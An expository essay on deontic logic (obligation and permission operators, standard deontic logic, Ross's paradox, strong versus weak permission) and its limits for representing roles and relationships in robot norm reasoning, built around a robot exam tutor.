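# Deontic logic in robot norm reasoning, and its limits for roles and relationships

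## Norms for robots and the question about roles

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its deontic operators mark an action or a state of affairs as obligatory (O), permitted (P) or forbidden (F). Researchers in machine ethics began using these operators in the 2000s to tell robots what they may and may not do, and the practice continues. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026), for example, encodes laws for robots in a logic with operators for permitted, obligated and forbidden. These operators apply to what an agent does, but much of everyday morality seems to depend on who the people involved are to each other. Some roboticists doubt that a system built on O, P and F takes proper account of those relationships.

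Suppose a student, Jesse, asks a robot tutor for the answer to question 7 during an exam. The robot should refuse and, ideally, be able to explain why. *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, by Wen, Han and Williams, uses this case, with a small humanoid robot called Nao as the teacher, and gives four possible replies. The robot could say only that it cannot give the answer. It could add that Jesse is taking an exam. It could instead appeal to the relationship, saying that Jesse is its student and that a good teacher does not give students the answers. Or it could mention both the exam and the relationship.

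The robot doesn't give Jesse the answer in any of the four, but it needs different information for each. The bare refusal requires only one entry, which forbids giving Jesse the answer. To mention the exam, the robot must also store the fact that an exam is under way and connect it to the prohibition. To mention the relationship, it must store the fact that it is Jesse's teacher, along with some rule about what teachers do.

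A robot must also know when not to refuse. If Jesse asks for the answer to question 7 the next day, after the papers have been handed in, a decent tutor would probably explain it. If a colleague who is marking the papers asks for the answer while the exam is still running, the robot can give it. A robot with a blanket ban on revealing the answer would wrongly refuse both requests. To avoid the first mistake, it needs to know whether the exam is over. To avoid the second, it seems to need a fact about the person asking, and much of the argument over roles is about how best to store such a fact.

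### What a norm is

The entry in favour of the prohibition, that tutors do not hand out answers in exams, is a norm. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for different members in different situations. Some of these rules, such as the one against causing needless harm, bind everybody, while others bind only certain people, such as leaders.

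Roboticists have wanted a tighter definition of a norm. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. People who break a norm are often criticized or punished, but the definition doesn't require punishment, because a community might maintain a norm without ever having to punish anyone.

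A norm differs from a preference or a goal in that people demand it of one another. Many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody insists that others do the same, so this is only a widespread preference. Queueing for the coffee is a norm, because people expect it of one another. In the exam room, Jesse's wish to pass is a goal, which Jesse would have whether or not anyone else cared. Values are more general than norms. Fairness, for example, is a value that presumably lies behind the exam rules, but it covers many actions in many settings and does not by itself specify what a tutor should do about question 7, as a norm does.

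This is a psychologist's definition, and it does not require a norm to be good. If tutors at a school routinely leaked answers and expected their colleagues to do the same, leaking would be the norm there, and a robot that learned its norms by watching them would learn to leak answers too.

A norm makes an action obligatory, permitted, or forbidden. An action is obligatory if not doing it breaks a norm, and forbidden if doing it breaks one. It is permitted if one may do it, and in ordinary speech "you may" usually suggests that one may also decline. Under plausible exam rules, Jesse's tutor must collect the papers when time runs out, may repeat the instructions for a student who did not hear them, and must not reveal answers.

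Ordinary speech also makes finer distinctions than O, P and F. *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (Malle) reports four studies in which people agreed on an order of severity among prohibitions, with "frowned upon" weaker than "unacceptable", which is in turn weaker than "forbidden". Prescriptions also vary in strength. The three operators therefore simplify norms even when roles are not involved, so a gap in what they can express need not be about roles such as teacher or friend.

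### Action, context, relationship and role

An action is something an agent does or leaves undone. Many of the actions relevant here involve both the agent and a person the action affects. For example, "giving the answer" is incomplete until we know who gives it and to whom.

Norms depend heavily on context, the set of circumstances that decides whether a norm applies. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) showed 80 people pictures of eight scenes, such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and gave them up to a minute per picture to type what one is supposed to do there, or what one is not allowed to do. The researchers took the ten most common answers of each kind for each scene. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. People typing against the clock may well name whatever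 is distinctive about a place, so these figures probably overstate how specific norms are to their context. A follow-up study in the same paper also suggests this, because participants who were shown prescriptions that others had produced for different scenes rejected them as not applying only about half the time.

In these experiments, the researchers treated a "context" as a pictured scene in which a person occupies a particular role, such as a waitress in a restaurant. Similarly, in their 2019 definition, Malle, Bello and Scheutz list the elements of a context as the place, the time, the type of event, who is present in what role, and the agent's own role. This matters for the dispute about roles because it makes a role one more feature of the situation, like the time of day. It is clearer to use "context" only for the facts other than roles that decide whether a norm applies. For example,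 if the robot's student Jesse is in the middle of an exam, the exam is part of the context, but being the robot's student is a role.

The boundary is partly a matter of convention. One could describe Jesse as holding the role of examinee, and then the exam would enter through a role.

A relationship is a social tie between two agents, such as a teacher and a student, a boss and an employee, or two friends. A role is a position in a relationship or an organisation that different agents could hold. If the tutor breaks down and a substitute takes over Jesse's class, the teacher's duties pass to the substitute. Friendship fits this pattern less neatly because nobody can send a substitute friend, but "friend" is still a role in the sense that different people can each be a friend to Jesse. An agent's role also depends on whom it is dealing with. The same robot may be a teacher to Jesse and a subordinate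 to the head of the school, and it would be a mistake for it to behave toward one as it does toward the other.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on building norms into learning agents, follows the literature in separating regulative norms from constitutive ones. Regulative norms, such as the rule against giving answers, specify what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Constitutive norms define what counts as a particular action, status or role in a given setting, and they include whatever rule makes the robot Jesse's tutor in the first place.

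Some acts are fine in one relationship and out of place in another. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, point out that a boss may give orders to an employee but the employee may not give orders to the boss, though they share a relationship and a workplace. In their other example, a user tells a chatbot that they feel lonely and depressed and have no one to talk to, and the chatbot declines to discuss the user's personal life and suggests looking elsewhere for help. This might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor or a financial adviser, but it looks like a serious fault in a chatbot that a wellness app uses to screen people's mental health.

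Wen, Han and Williams give an example from an office. Someone asks a robot to tell Riley to take out the trash. The robot declines because Riley is its supervisor, and a subordinate does not assign tasks to a supervisor. If the robot were Riley's supervisor, the instruction would be ordinary.

The office example isolates the effect of a role better than the exam example does. Wen and colleagues concede that it could be wrong for anyone, whatever their role, to give answers to a student doing coursework. If so, a tutor that tells Jesse "I can't, because I am your teacher" falsely suggests that a janitor or an older sibling would have been free to help. The exam is still a reasonable case, but whether the role makes the act wrong is a separate question from whether the robot needs to know about the role to behave and explain itself well.

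### What a morally competent robot needs

In *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014), the psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz give the best-known general account of what a robot would need. They argue that any robot that works with people or looks after them needs moral competence, which they divide into four parts. The first is a system of norms, with the language and concepts to talk about them. The second is moral cognition and affect, the ability to judge an act against those norms and respond to violations. The third is the ability to make decisions and act in keeping with the norms. The fourth is moral communication, which lets the robot explain its own conduct and address the conduct of others. Jesse's tutor uses all four within a few seconds: it holds a norm about exams, recognises that the request would break it, withholds the answer and says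 why. A 2015 version lists moral vocabulary separately, as a fifth element, but the substance barely changes.

Every part of this scheme draws on the system of norms. If that system contains no information about who is whose teacher, the robot's judgements, decisions and explanations will lack it too, unless it comes from another source.

### Wen's claim, read three ways

*Toward Hybrid Relational-Normative Models of Robot Cognition* (Wen, 2021) starts from that worry. Ruchen Wen, then at the Colorado School of Mines, observes that research on norm representations is extensive, rests on deontology (the family of ethical theories that judges an act by whether it conforms to moral rules), and often uses deontic operators to indicate whether an action is permissible. She writes that even work based on virtue ethics, which starts from the agent's character, has not used representations of roles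 or relationships, which implies that the deontic work has not either.

Wen makes the claim in a three-page paper that sets out a research plan, and she does not present it as the result of a survey. She cites three works for the point about operators and one for the point about virtue ethics. In one of the three, *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2017) ascribe four properties to the human norm system: flexible learning within a general logical format, structured representations, context-sensitive activation, and continuous updating. Roles are not on this list, but two years later two of these researchers counted roles as part of context. Whether this line of work "leaves out" roles therefore depends on whether treating them as part of context counts as leaving them out.

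It also depends on which claim one means. Wen's remark supports at least three, and people who cite it tend to switch from one to another.

One possible complaint is that the operators themselves leave out roles. F marks an act as forbidden but has no place for "teacher" or "student". Checking this would require looking at how logicians define the operators, and a survey of robots would not help. The omission may not matter, since the rest of a formula might specify the role. Wen's own later work with Han and Williams keeps O, P and F and adds a place for roles beside them.

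A different claim concerns the systems that researchers have built. A single counterexample would count against the sweeping version, that no robot before 2021 stored roles and reasoned with them. Wen and colleagues later made the more cautious claim that most computational work on how robots respond to norm violations relied on norms and contexts without relationships in them. Including roles in a specification also doesn't show that a robot could use them. Malle and colleagues included roles in context in 2019, but they were describing what a robot ought to recognise, and they said in the same paper that the artificial agents of the day could not recognise relations of the kind "this person in this role performs this action".

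Recent work is also mixed. *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether robots follow unspoken social norms, includes social relationships among its five kinds of norm, but only one of its eleven task types, giving priority to an elder, falls in that category. *RobotEQ* (2026) goes further, with a separate document of norms for each robot role, including teaching assistant. A language model drafts each document, experts revise it, and the robot's own model receives the relevant text in its prompt. Jesse's tutor could use a similar system. But these norms are written in prose, so such a system offers little evidence about whether deontic operators can accommodate roles.

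The remaining claim belongs to moral philosophy. Wen adopts the view from Confucian role ethics that moral norms and virtues derive from the social roles people assume, and that those roles depend on their relationships. On this view, the tutor has a duty not to give Jesse the answer because it is Jesse's teacher. The rival view is that a general rule against helping people cheat comes first and applies to teachers as it does to everyone else. Discoveries about notation or existing robots would not settle which view is right, and an engineer could add roles to a robot's norms while rejecting the Confucian account of where norms come from. The tutor would refuse Jesse's request on either view, but would give a different reason when Jesse asked why.

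## Obligation and permission as logical operators

Whether O, P and F can represent a role depends on how logicians define them. The definitions rest on an old comparison with necessity and possibility, in which obligatory (O) corresponds to necessary, permitted (P) to possible, and forbidden (F) to impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces the comparison to at least the tenth century in Islamic thought, and to before the fourteenth in Europe. The comparison fails in one respect, because whatever is necessary is true, but people often neglect their obligations. A logic of obligation must therefore leave out the principle that whatever is obligatory happens.

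### From acts to sentences

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright turned the comparison into a working symbolic logic in a 1951 paper in the journal *Mind*. Ernst Mally had tried in 1926, but in his system the claim that something ought to be so was equivalent to the claim that it is so.

In *Deontic Logic*, a reprint of his 1951 paper, von Wright (1956) applies the operators to acts, by which he means kinds of deed, such as theft or smoking, rather than any particular theft. He takes permission as basic. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if leaving it undone is forbidden. He calls an act indifferent if both doing it and not doing it are permitted, as with smoking in a smoking compartment.

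Von Wright's logic relies mainly on two principles. The first is that doing A or B is permitted exactly when A is permitted or B is permitted. The second, the Principle of Permission, is that for any act, either the act or its omission is permitted. Von Wright wondered whether a code that forbade both an act and its omission would be illogical, and at first found no clear answer in ordinary language. But forbidding the omission of A makes A obligatory, so such a code would make A obligatory and forbidden at once, and he thought speakers would refuse to call one act both.

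With these principles, von Wright could check any formula of the system mechanically, using truth tables. But the restriction to acts limited which formulas he could write. "Smoking" names an act and is not a statement, so the 1951 notation cannot combine a plain fact with a deontic claim, as in "if an exam is under way, giving answers is forbidden". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* points out that the notation also cannot express a violation, because a violation consists of an obligation plus the fact that someone did not meet it.

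Within a few years Arthur Prior, Alan Ross Anderson, Stig Kanger and Jaakko Hintikka had all attached the operators to whole sentences instead, and von Wright soon followed. O now goes in front of "the tutor collects the papers" rather than "collecting the papers". The best-known resulting system is standard deontic logic, or SDL. It is standard in that logicians measure other systems against it, but critics have attacked each of its distinctive principles.

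### The axioms of SDL

SDL starts from ordinary propositional logic, in which letters such as p and q stand for sentences, and the signs ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". It adds one new symbol, O. If p is a sentence, then O p is a sentence too, which reads "it is obligatory that p". The other two operators are abbreviations:

- P p means ¬O¬p. Something is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory.
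- F p means O¬p. Something is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory.

Let a be the sentence "the tutor gives Jesse the answer to question 7". The exam rule is then F a, which means O¬a. We could instead start from P, as von Wright did, and define O p as ¬P¬p. "Permitted" here means only that there is no obligation to the contrary.

SDL includes every truth of propositional logic and the usual rule that q follows from p and "if p then q". It adds two axioms and one rule.

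Axiom K is O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory, then its "then" part is obligatory too. Suppose it is obligatory that, if the tutor collects the papers, it counts them. If collecting them is also obligatory, then so is counting them.

Under axiom **D**, O p → ¬O¬p, nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. By the definition of P, this is equivalent to O p → P p, so whatever is obligatory is permitted. D is von Wright's Principle of Permission applied to sentences.

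Under the rule of **necessitation**, if p is a theorem, then O p is a theorem, so whatever logic alone guarantees is obligatory. The rule applies only to theorems, so we can't use it to conclude that the tutor ought to leak the answer just because it does.

The axioms K and D give SDL its other name, KD. Together with the definitions, D guarantees that every sentence falls into exactly one of three classes: obligatory, forbidden, or optional (neither obligatory nor forbidden). D also rules out genuine conflicts of duty. Someone who promises one friend to come to dinner and promises another to stay away seems to have two obligations that cannot both be met, but in SDL that description is a contradiction.

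Necessitation looks strange at first because it makes it obligatory that the tutor either gives Jesse the answer or doesn't. Von Wright declined to count such empty obligations as truths of logic because he could find no decisive argument for or against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the rule as mostly a convenience, which keeps SDL inside a well-studied family of modal logics. In von Wright's own system, the empty obligations follow once any act is obligatory, so accepting them excludes only a code that obliges nobody to do anything. Such a code may be possible, since there may have been no obligations before there were rational beings, but the rules of an exam always oblige someone to do something.

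### Ideal worlds and the relation that picks them out

The axioms fix which formulas follow from which. To give the formulas meaning, logicians use possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. A model of SDL contains a set of worlds, a record of which sentences are true at each, and an accessibility relation. For any world w, the relation picks out the worlds that are ideal by w's standards, those in which everything obligatory at w is the case. The truth conditions are then:

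- O p is true at w if p is true at every world accessible from w.
- P p is true at w if p is true at one or more of them.
- F p is true at w if p is true at none of them.

The word "ideal" is customary, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* cautions that it is "not innocent", and the main entry prefers "acceptable". For example, a tutor that follows the exam rules exactly and never does anything kind beyond them has met its obligations, but few people would call the result ideal.

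SDL requires only that the accessibility relation be serial, which means that every world has at least one ideal world accessible from it. Axiom D depends on this. If O p and O¬p were both true at a world w, then p and ¬p would both be true at every world accessible from w. This is impossible, because seriality guarantees that there is at least one such world. Without seriality, a world might have no ideal worlds. Every sentence would then count as true at all of them, since there would be no counterexample, so at that world everything would be both obligatory and forbidden, and nothing would be permitted.

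A world need not be accessible from itself. If every world were, O p would imply p, and nobody could ever break a rule. But some worlds may be accessible from themselves, since a world in which everyone does what they should can be ideal by its own standards. The relation therefore need not be irreflexive.

Banning worlds that are accessible from themselves would not change which formulas are theorems, but it would exclude many natural models. It would also prevent logicians from guaranteeing a principle that some of them want to add to SDL, O(O p → p), which says roughly that obligations ought to be met. That principle is guaranteed only if every ideal world is accessible from itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that SDL does not include the principle, using three worlds, i, j and k, where only j is accessible from i and only k is accessible from j. Let p be true at k and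 false at j. Then p is obligatory at j but false there, and since j is the only ideal world for i, the principle fails at i.

### A model of the exam

Four worlds are enough to model Jesse's exam. The letter a still stands for "the tutor gives Jesse the answer to question 7", while c stands for "the tutor collects the papers when time runs out" and r for "the tutor repeats the instructions". In the actual world, w0, the tutor has collected the papers but has also given Jesse the answer.

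| World | a (gives the answer) | c (collects the papers) | r (repeats the instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w0, actual | true | true | false |
| w1 | false | true | true |
| w2 | false | true | false |
| w3 | true | false | false |

Let w1 and w2 be the ideal worlds from the standpoint of all four worlds. Every world then has two worlds accessible from it, so the relation is serial, and w1 and w2 are each accessible from themselves. What is obligatory, permitted or forbidden at w0 depends only on what is true at w1 and w2.

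| Formula | What holds at w1 and w2 | At w0 |
|---|---|---|
| O c | c is true at both | true |
| F a | a is false at both | true |
| P a | a is false at both | false |
| O r | r is false at w2 | false |
| F r | r is true at w1 | false |
| P r | r is true at w1 | true |
| P ¬r | r is false at w2 | true |

So the tutor must collect the papers, must not give the answer, and may repeat the instructions or not. These match the exam room's rules because whoever builds the model chooses the ideal worlds to fit them. The logic is used only to derive what else follows from that choice.

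At w0, both a and F a are true. The tutor violates the prohibition by giving the answer. SDL can express this violation consistently as a ∧ O¬a, because a can be true at w0 and false at every world accessible from it. At w1 and w2 the prohibition still holds, but a is false, so there is no violation.

Anderson and Kanger record violations another way, by adding a special sentence to a logic of necessity. In a version close to Anderson's, the sentence s means that some requirement has gone unmet, and O p means that, necessarily, if p is false then s is true. If we also assume that s is avoidable, this yields every theorem of SDL and, if the underlying logic of necessity is weak enough, nothing further about O. In the exam model, s would be true at w0 and w3.

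It would not show that the tutor breaks one rule at w0 and two at w3. SDL's own semantics has the same weakness, because it sorts worlds into ideal and non-ideal without ranking the non-ideal ones. This matters when we ask what the tutor should do after leaking the answer. Presumably it should tell the head of the school. But the ideal worlds contain no leak, and so no report of one, which makes it obligatory at w0 that the tutor not report the leak. Roderick Chisholm built a well-known puzzle on duties of this kind in 1963.

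### Post the letter or burn it

SDL also has theorems that many people find hard to accept. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published the oldest example in 1941, ten years before von Wright's paper. Suppose you ought to post a letter. Let m be "you post the letter" and b be "you burn the letter".

1. m → (m ∨ b). This is a truth of propositional logic: if you post the letter, you post it or burn it.
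2. O(m → (m ∨ b)). From line 1, by necessitation.
3. O(m → (m ∨ b)) → (O m → O(m ∨ b)). An instance of K.
4. O m → O(m ∨ b). From lines 2 and 3.
5. O m. The assumption that you ought to post the letter.
6. O(m ∨ b). From lines 4 and 5.

You therefore ought to post the letter or burn it. The reasoning in lines 1 to 4 works for any two sentences p and q: if p → q is a theorem, then O p → O q is a theorem too. Logicians call this rule RM, or inheritance, because the consequences of an obligatory sentence inherit its status. The rule applies here because if you post the letter in every ideal world, then you also post it or burn it in every ideal world. The proof doesn't use axiom D. Von Wright's first system already had the problem, since one of the laws he lists is that an obligation to do A, or an obligation to do B, entails an obligation to do A or B.

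The new obligation troubles people because burning the letter satisfies it. In the exam model, O c implies O(c ∨ a), an obligation to collect the papers or give Jesse the answer. At w3 the tutor has left the papers on the desks and given Jesse the answer, so it has met this obligation despite breaking both rules.

Defenders of SDL think the inference is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen attributed the paradox to an elementary confusion in 1971, while Hector-Neri Castañeda explained it in 1981 by the way people talk. If someone knows that John must post the letter but says only that he must post it or burn it, the statement sounds wrong because it misleads by leaving out useful information, though it may still be true.

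The formal facts support the defence. Line 6 does not imply that you may burn the letter. If burning it is forbidden, it stays forbidden, and O(m ∨ b) and F b together entail O m. "You must post it or burn it" seems to offer a choice because of how people interpret "or" in permissions, which is a separate puzzle.

This explains why nobody would say line 6 aloud. It does less to explain why someone who burns the letter should be able to claim truthfully that they met one of their obligations. Critics can also point to cases where the conclusion of an RM inference seems false, not just misleading. Lennart Åqvist published one in 1967 about a guard who ought to know that a robbery is going on. In an exam room version of the case, Jesse is cheating, and a tutor that is supposed to watch the room ought to know it. Only truths can be known, so "the tutor knows that Jesse is cheating" implies "Jesse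 is cheating", and it follows by RM that Jesse ought to be cheating.

One can reply that the tutor's duty is conditional (it ought to know about the cheating if there is any), and that SDL handles conditional duties badly for reasons unrelated to RM. Castañeda and others replied similarly to Prior's Good Samaritan paradox, in which a duty to help the victim of a robbery seems to imply that the robbery ought to have happened. This is a good reply for the exam case, but it doesn't resolve Ross's paradox, because the duty to post the letter is unconditional.

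The more drastic response is to give up RM. One way is to change the semantics so that each world has a list of sets of worlds instead of a single set of ideal worlds. O p is true at a world if the set of worlds where p holds is on that world's list. The list can include the set for "you post the letter" without including the larger set for "you post it or burn it".

But giving up RM also means losing inferences that most people want. If the tutor must collect the papers and lock them away, it surely must collect them, and in SDL this step is a case of RM. Keeping the step can still lead to Ross's conclusion, because "you post the letter" is logically equivalent to "you post the letter, and you post it or burn it". If O treats equivalent sentences alike, and an obligation to do two things includes an obligation to do each, then an obligation to post the letter implies an obligation to post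 it or burn it. A logician who wants to avoid this must either restrict the step from "both" to "each" or deny that equivalent sentences are interchangeable after O. There are systems of both kinds.

Neither move looks necessary for a robot that only checks whether a planned act is forbidden. An automated theorem prover for SDL could derive endless obligations like line 6, but burning the letter would still fail the check. This defence is much weaker for a robot that scores its conduct by counting the obligations it has met, because burning the letter could raise its score.

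### One sentence and no agent

Grammatically, O behaves like "not". It takes one sentence and makes another, with no second place for the person who has the obligation. O c is true at w0 because c is true at w1 and w2, and the calculation would be the same if c stood for "it is raining in Helsinki". The English sentence that c abbreviates mentions the tutor, but c is a single letter with no parts, so no rule of SDL can refer to the tutor.

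For this reason many philosophers read O p as "it ought to be the case that p", and distinguish what ought to be the case from what somebody ought to do. "The papers ought to be in the box by noon" can be true even if it is nobody's job to put them there. A common proposal is that Jane ought to do something exactly when it ought to be the case that she does it. To write this down, logicians add a second operator, read "Jane brings it about that".

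The added operator distinguishes duties that SDL cannot. Let g be "Jesse has the answer". In SDL, O¬g means that Jesse ought not to have the answer, but it leaves open who is responsible. With the added operator, one can write that the tutor ought not to bring about g, a duty it meets by keeping quiet. One can also write that the tutor ought to bring about ¬g. This is usually a stronger demand, because the tutor must also stop other students from whispering the answer. In both formulas, the tutor's name is part of the added operator, and O still applies to a single sentence.

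The letters in von Wright's 1951 system stand for acts that anyone might perform, so its formulas don't specify an agent. Von Wright recognized this and ended the paper by suggesting how to make deontic claims "relative", using forms such as "x is permitted to do A" or "x permits y to do A" and adding words like "somebody" and "everybody". He warned that the resulting systems would be considerably more complex, and that a mechanical test for logical truth would be available in many interesting cases but not all.

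## What it means for an action to be permitted

Von Wright's phrase "x permits y to do A" describes someone granting permission. In SDL, P p means only that there is no obligation to the contrary, so nobody needs to have granted anything. Von Wright separated these two ideas in his 1963 book *Norm and Action*. An action is weakly permitted when no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted when some norm expressly allows it. Logicians have since divided permission further, as Sven Ove Hansson describes in "The Varieties of Permission" (2013). According to *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012), most logicians long overlooked such differences and treated permission as the absence of a contrary obligation.

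Suppose the norm base of Jesse's robot tutor has three entries: it must collect the papers when time runs out, it must not give students the answers, and it may repeat the instructions. Jesse asks the robot to open a window. Opening the window is weakly permitted because no entry forbids it, but it is not strongly permitted because no entry allows it. Repeating the instructions is both weakly and strongly permitted, and giving students the answers is neither.

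SDL has no formula for this difference. It is a theorem of SDL that every act is either permitted or forbidden, and whoever builds a model must decide whether the window is open in the ideal worlds. The model therefore treats an open window as permitted or forbidden even if nobody ever ruled on it. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives the example of a set of rules that allows people to have cats or not to have them, and doesn't mention bobcats. If some ideal worlds contain cats and some contain bobcats, SDL counts both animals as permitted in the same sense.

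Legal logicians usually call an act strongly permitted if the norms entail that it is permitted, and weakly permitted if the norms don't entail that it is forbidden. With w for "the tutor opens the window", neither P w nor F w follows from the tutor's three entries, so opening the window is only weakly permitted. A robot can run both checks on the same norm base to tell an express permission from a gap, but it still needs a policy for how to act when there is a gap.

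### Whatever is not forbidden

The best-known policy is the closure rule, "whatever is not forbidden is permitted". In the weak sense of "permitted", the rule is true by definition and gives a robot no new information. It matters only when a designer uses it to authorize the robot to do anything its norm base doesn't forbid.

The main argument for treating whatever is not forbidden as permitted is that the robot could hardly act otherwise. While the tutor collects the papers, it turns its head, opens its hand and picks a route between the desks, and nobody could list every such movement in advance. The opposite rule, that whatever is not expressly permitted is forbidden, would prevent the robot from doing almost anything. It can also lead to a contradiction. The tutor's norm base contains no permission to open the window and none to leave it shut, so the rule would forbid both, which axiom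 D excludes. A designer could avoid the contradiction by applying the rule to acts but not to omissions, but the robot would then mostly stand still.

One objection to the closure rule is that a gap in the norm base may only show that the list is incomplete. Suppose Jesse writes "12" beside question 7 and asks the robot tutor whether that is right. The norm base forbids giving the answer, but whoever wrote it didn't think about confirming one. Under the closure rule, the robot is permitted to nod, which helps Jesse nearly as much as announcing the answer would.

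Computer scientists know this problem from databases. If an airline's timetable shows no flight to Oslo on Tuesday, a program can safely conclude that there isn't one, because the airline lists all its flights. Nobody compiles social norms so thoroughly. A norm base built from the lists that people typed for Malle, Rosen and colleagues would probably miss many norms, since other participants who were shown prescriptions taken from different scenes accepted about half of them.

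Missing norms about roles have the same effect. If the office robot's norm base contains nothing about subordinates giving orders to supervisors, the closure rule permits the robot to tell its supervisor, Riley, to take out the trash. The robot then acts as though roles made no difference, rather than treating the question as undecided.

English lawyers generally apply the closure rule to private citizens, who may do anything the law doesn't forbid, but not to public bodies, which need legal authority to act. A robot's designers could divide its acts in a similar way. Opening a window is easy to undo, so the absence of a prohibition might be enough to permit it, while the robot could ask a member of staff before doing anything that concerns the exam itself. This seems better than applying either rule to every act, though someone must list the minor acts, and the list may be incomplete.

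The distinction also affects what the robot tutor can honestly tell Jesse. It can say that the rules allow repeating the instructions, but it can say only that it knows of no rule against opening the window.

### Permissions that make exceptions

A new prohibition can remove a weak permission without conflicting with anything in the norm base. If the school adds a rule that windows must stay shut during exams, for example, opening the window during an exam is no longer weakly permitted. A strong permission is its own entry in the norm base, so a new prohibition can conflict with it. Lawmakers often intend such a conflict, because they write permissions to make exceptions.

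Suppose the exam rules forbid the robot tutor to give anyone the answers during the exam, but allow it to give them to staff who are marking. During the exam, a colleague who is marking asks for the answer to question 7. Let g be "the tutor gives the colleague the answer". The prohibition yields O¬g and the permission yields ¬O¬g. These contradict each other in SDL, and since anything follows from a contradiction, the tutor could derive an obligation to do anything at all, including destroying the exam papers.

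A weak permission can't make the exception either, because it exists only where there is no prohibition. The robot needs an express permission and the information that it defeats this prohibition. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* describes two ways logicians have arranged this. A permission may rebut the prohibition by supporting the opposite conclusion and prevailing, or undercut it by blocking the step from the rule to its conclusion in this case.

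The norm base needs priorities between particular norms, because neither permissions nor prohibitions can always take priority. Jesse's tutor presumably also has a general permission to answer students' questions. If permissions always took priority, this one would override the ban on giving answers, and the tutor would have to treat Jesse's request during the exam as permissible. Always putting prohibitions first would stop the tutor from giving answers to the colleague who is marking. Designers can base the priorities on how specific the norms are or on who issued them.

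Writing the exception into the rule removes the need for a separate permission. Piazza and Sabatini (2025) do this for a religious duty in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*. A man who prays ought to wear tefillin, the small leather boxes that observant Jews put on for prayer, unless it is night. Their rule includes a list of facts that block it, one of which is nightfall. The exam rule could similarly be "do not give the answers, unless the person asking is marking the papers". The robot then needs no ranking for this case, but someone has to find and edit every prohibition that a new exception affects. Giving the colleague the answers is also only weakly permitted, because the edited rule no longer forbids it but doesn't expressly allow it.

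### Negative and positive permission

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre defined these ideas precisely in a 2003 paper on permission in input/output logic. This logic treats a norm as a pair, made up of a condition and what is required when the condition holds, rather than as a sentence that is true or false. Given the facts as input, it returns the requirements that apply and their logical consequences. Makinson and van der Torre add a second list of pairs for explicit permissions. According to Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023), negative permission depends only on the list of requirements, while two kinds of positive permission, static and dynamic, depend on both lists.

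A small exam code shows how they differ. It has two requirements and one permission:

- (an exam is running, the tutor does not give answers)
- (an exam is running, the tutor speaks quietly)
- permission: (a student did not hear, the tutor repeats the instructions)

Negative permission is another name for weak permission. In this sense, the tutor may open the window during the exam because the requirements don't output "the tutor does not open the window".

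To find the static permissions, one treats an explicit permission as a requirement and looks at the output. If an exam is running and a student did not hear, the output includes "the tutor repeats the instructions and speaks quietly", so the tutor is positively permitted to do that. Opening the window is still not in the output. Makinson and van der Torre add only one explicit permission at a time, because someone can be permitted to do each of two things without being permitted to do both.

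An action is dynamically permitted if rule-makers could not forbid it without contradicting something the code expressly allows. Suppose the school considers a ban on repeating the instructions in the last ten minutes. The code expressly allows repeating them to students who did not hear, and the ban would cover those students too. Repeating the instructions in the last ten minutes is therefore dynamically permitted, although the code never mentions the last ten minutes. Opening the window is not dynamically permitted, because the school can ban it without contradicting the code.

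When a code both requires something and expressly permits the opposite, the 2003 account treats the whole code as inconsistent. Stolpe's *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* avoids this by giving explicit permissions priority over obligations. When the two clash, it cuts back the obligations until they no longer imply a prohibition on the permitted action, using a technique that logicians developed for giving up a belief while keeping as many others as possible. This gives the right result for the colleague who is marking, but it would give the wrong one for the tutor's general permission to answer questions, unless someone first narrowed that permission to exclude exams.

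### Tea or coffee

If a host tells you that you may take tea or coffee, you will normally conclude that you may take tea and that you may take coffee. Hans Kamp called this free choice permission in a 1973 paper. The conclusion doesn't follow in SDL, where P(p ∨ q) is true if p ∨ q holds in at least one ideal world. A world with coffee and no tea is enough. In the earlier exam model, the tutor may repeat the instructions. It is therefore also true in SDL that the tutor may repeat the instructions or give Jesse the answer, even though giving the answer is forbidden.

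The obvious repair is to add the missing principle to SDL. It fails in two steps, for any sentences p and q:

1. P p → P(p ∨ q). This is already a theorem of SDL, because an ideal world where p is true is also one where p ∨ q is true.
2. P(p ∨ q) → P q. This is the free choice principle.

Together, SDL and the free choice principle give P p → P q. If the tutor may repeat the instructions, it may give Jesse the answer, and it may set fire to the school. The combined system is also inconsistent. SDL makes every logical truth obligatory and therefore, by axiom D, permitted. With free choice, contradictions are then permitted too, but SDL always forbids them.

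Free choice also explains part of the trouble with Ross's letter. Axiom D lets us infer "you may post the letter or burn it" from "you must post the letter or burn it", and free choice then lets us infer "you may burn it". A listener who draws the last inference will reject Ross's conclusion that you must post the letter or burn it.

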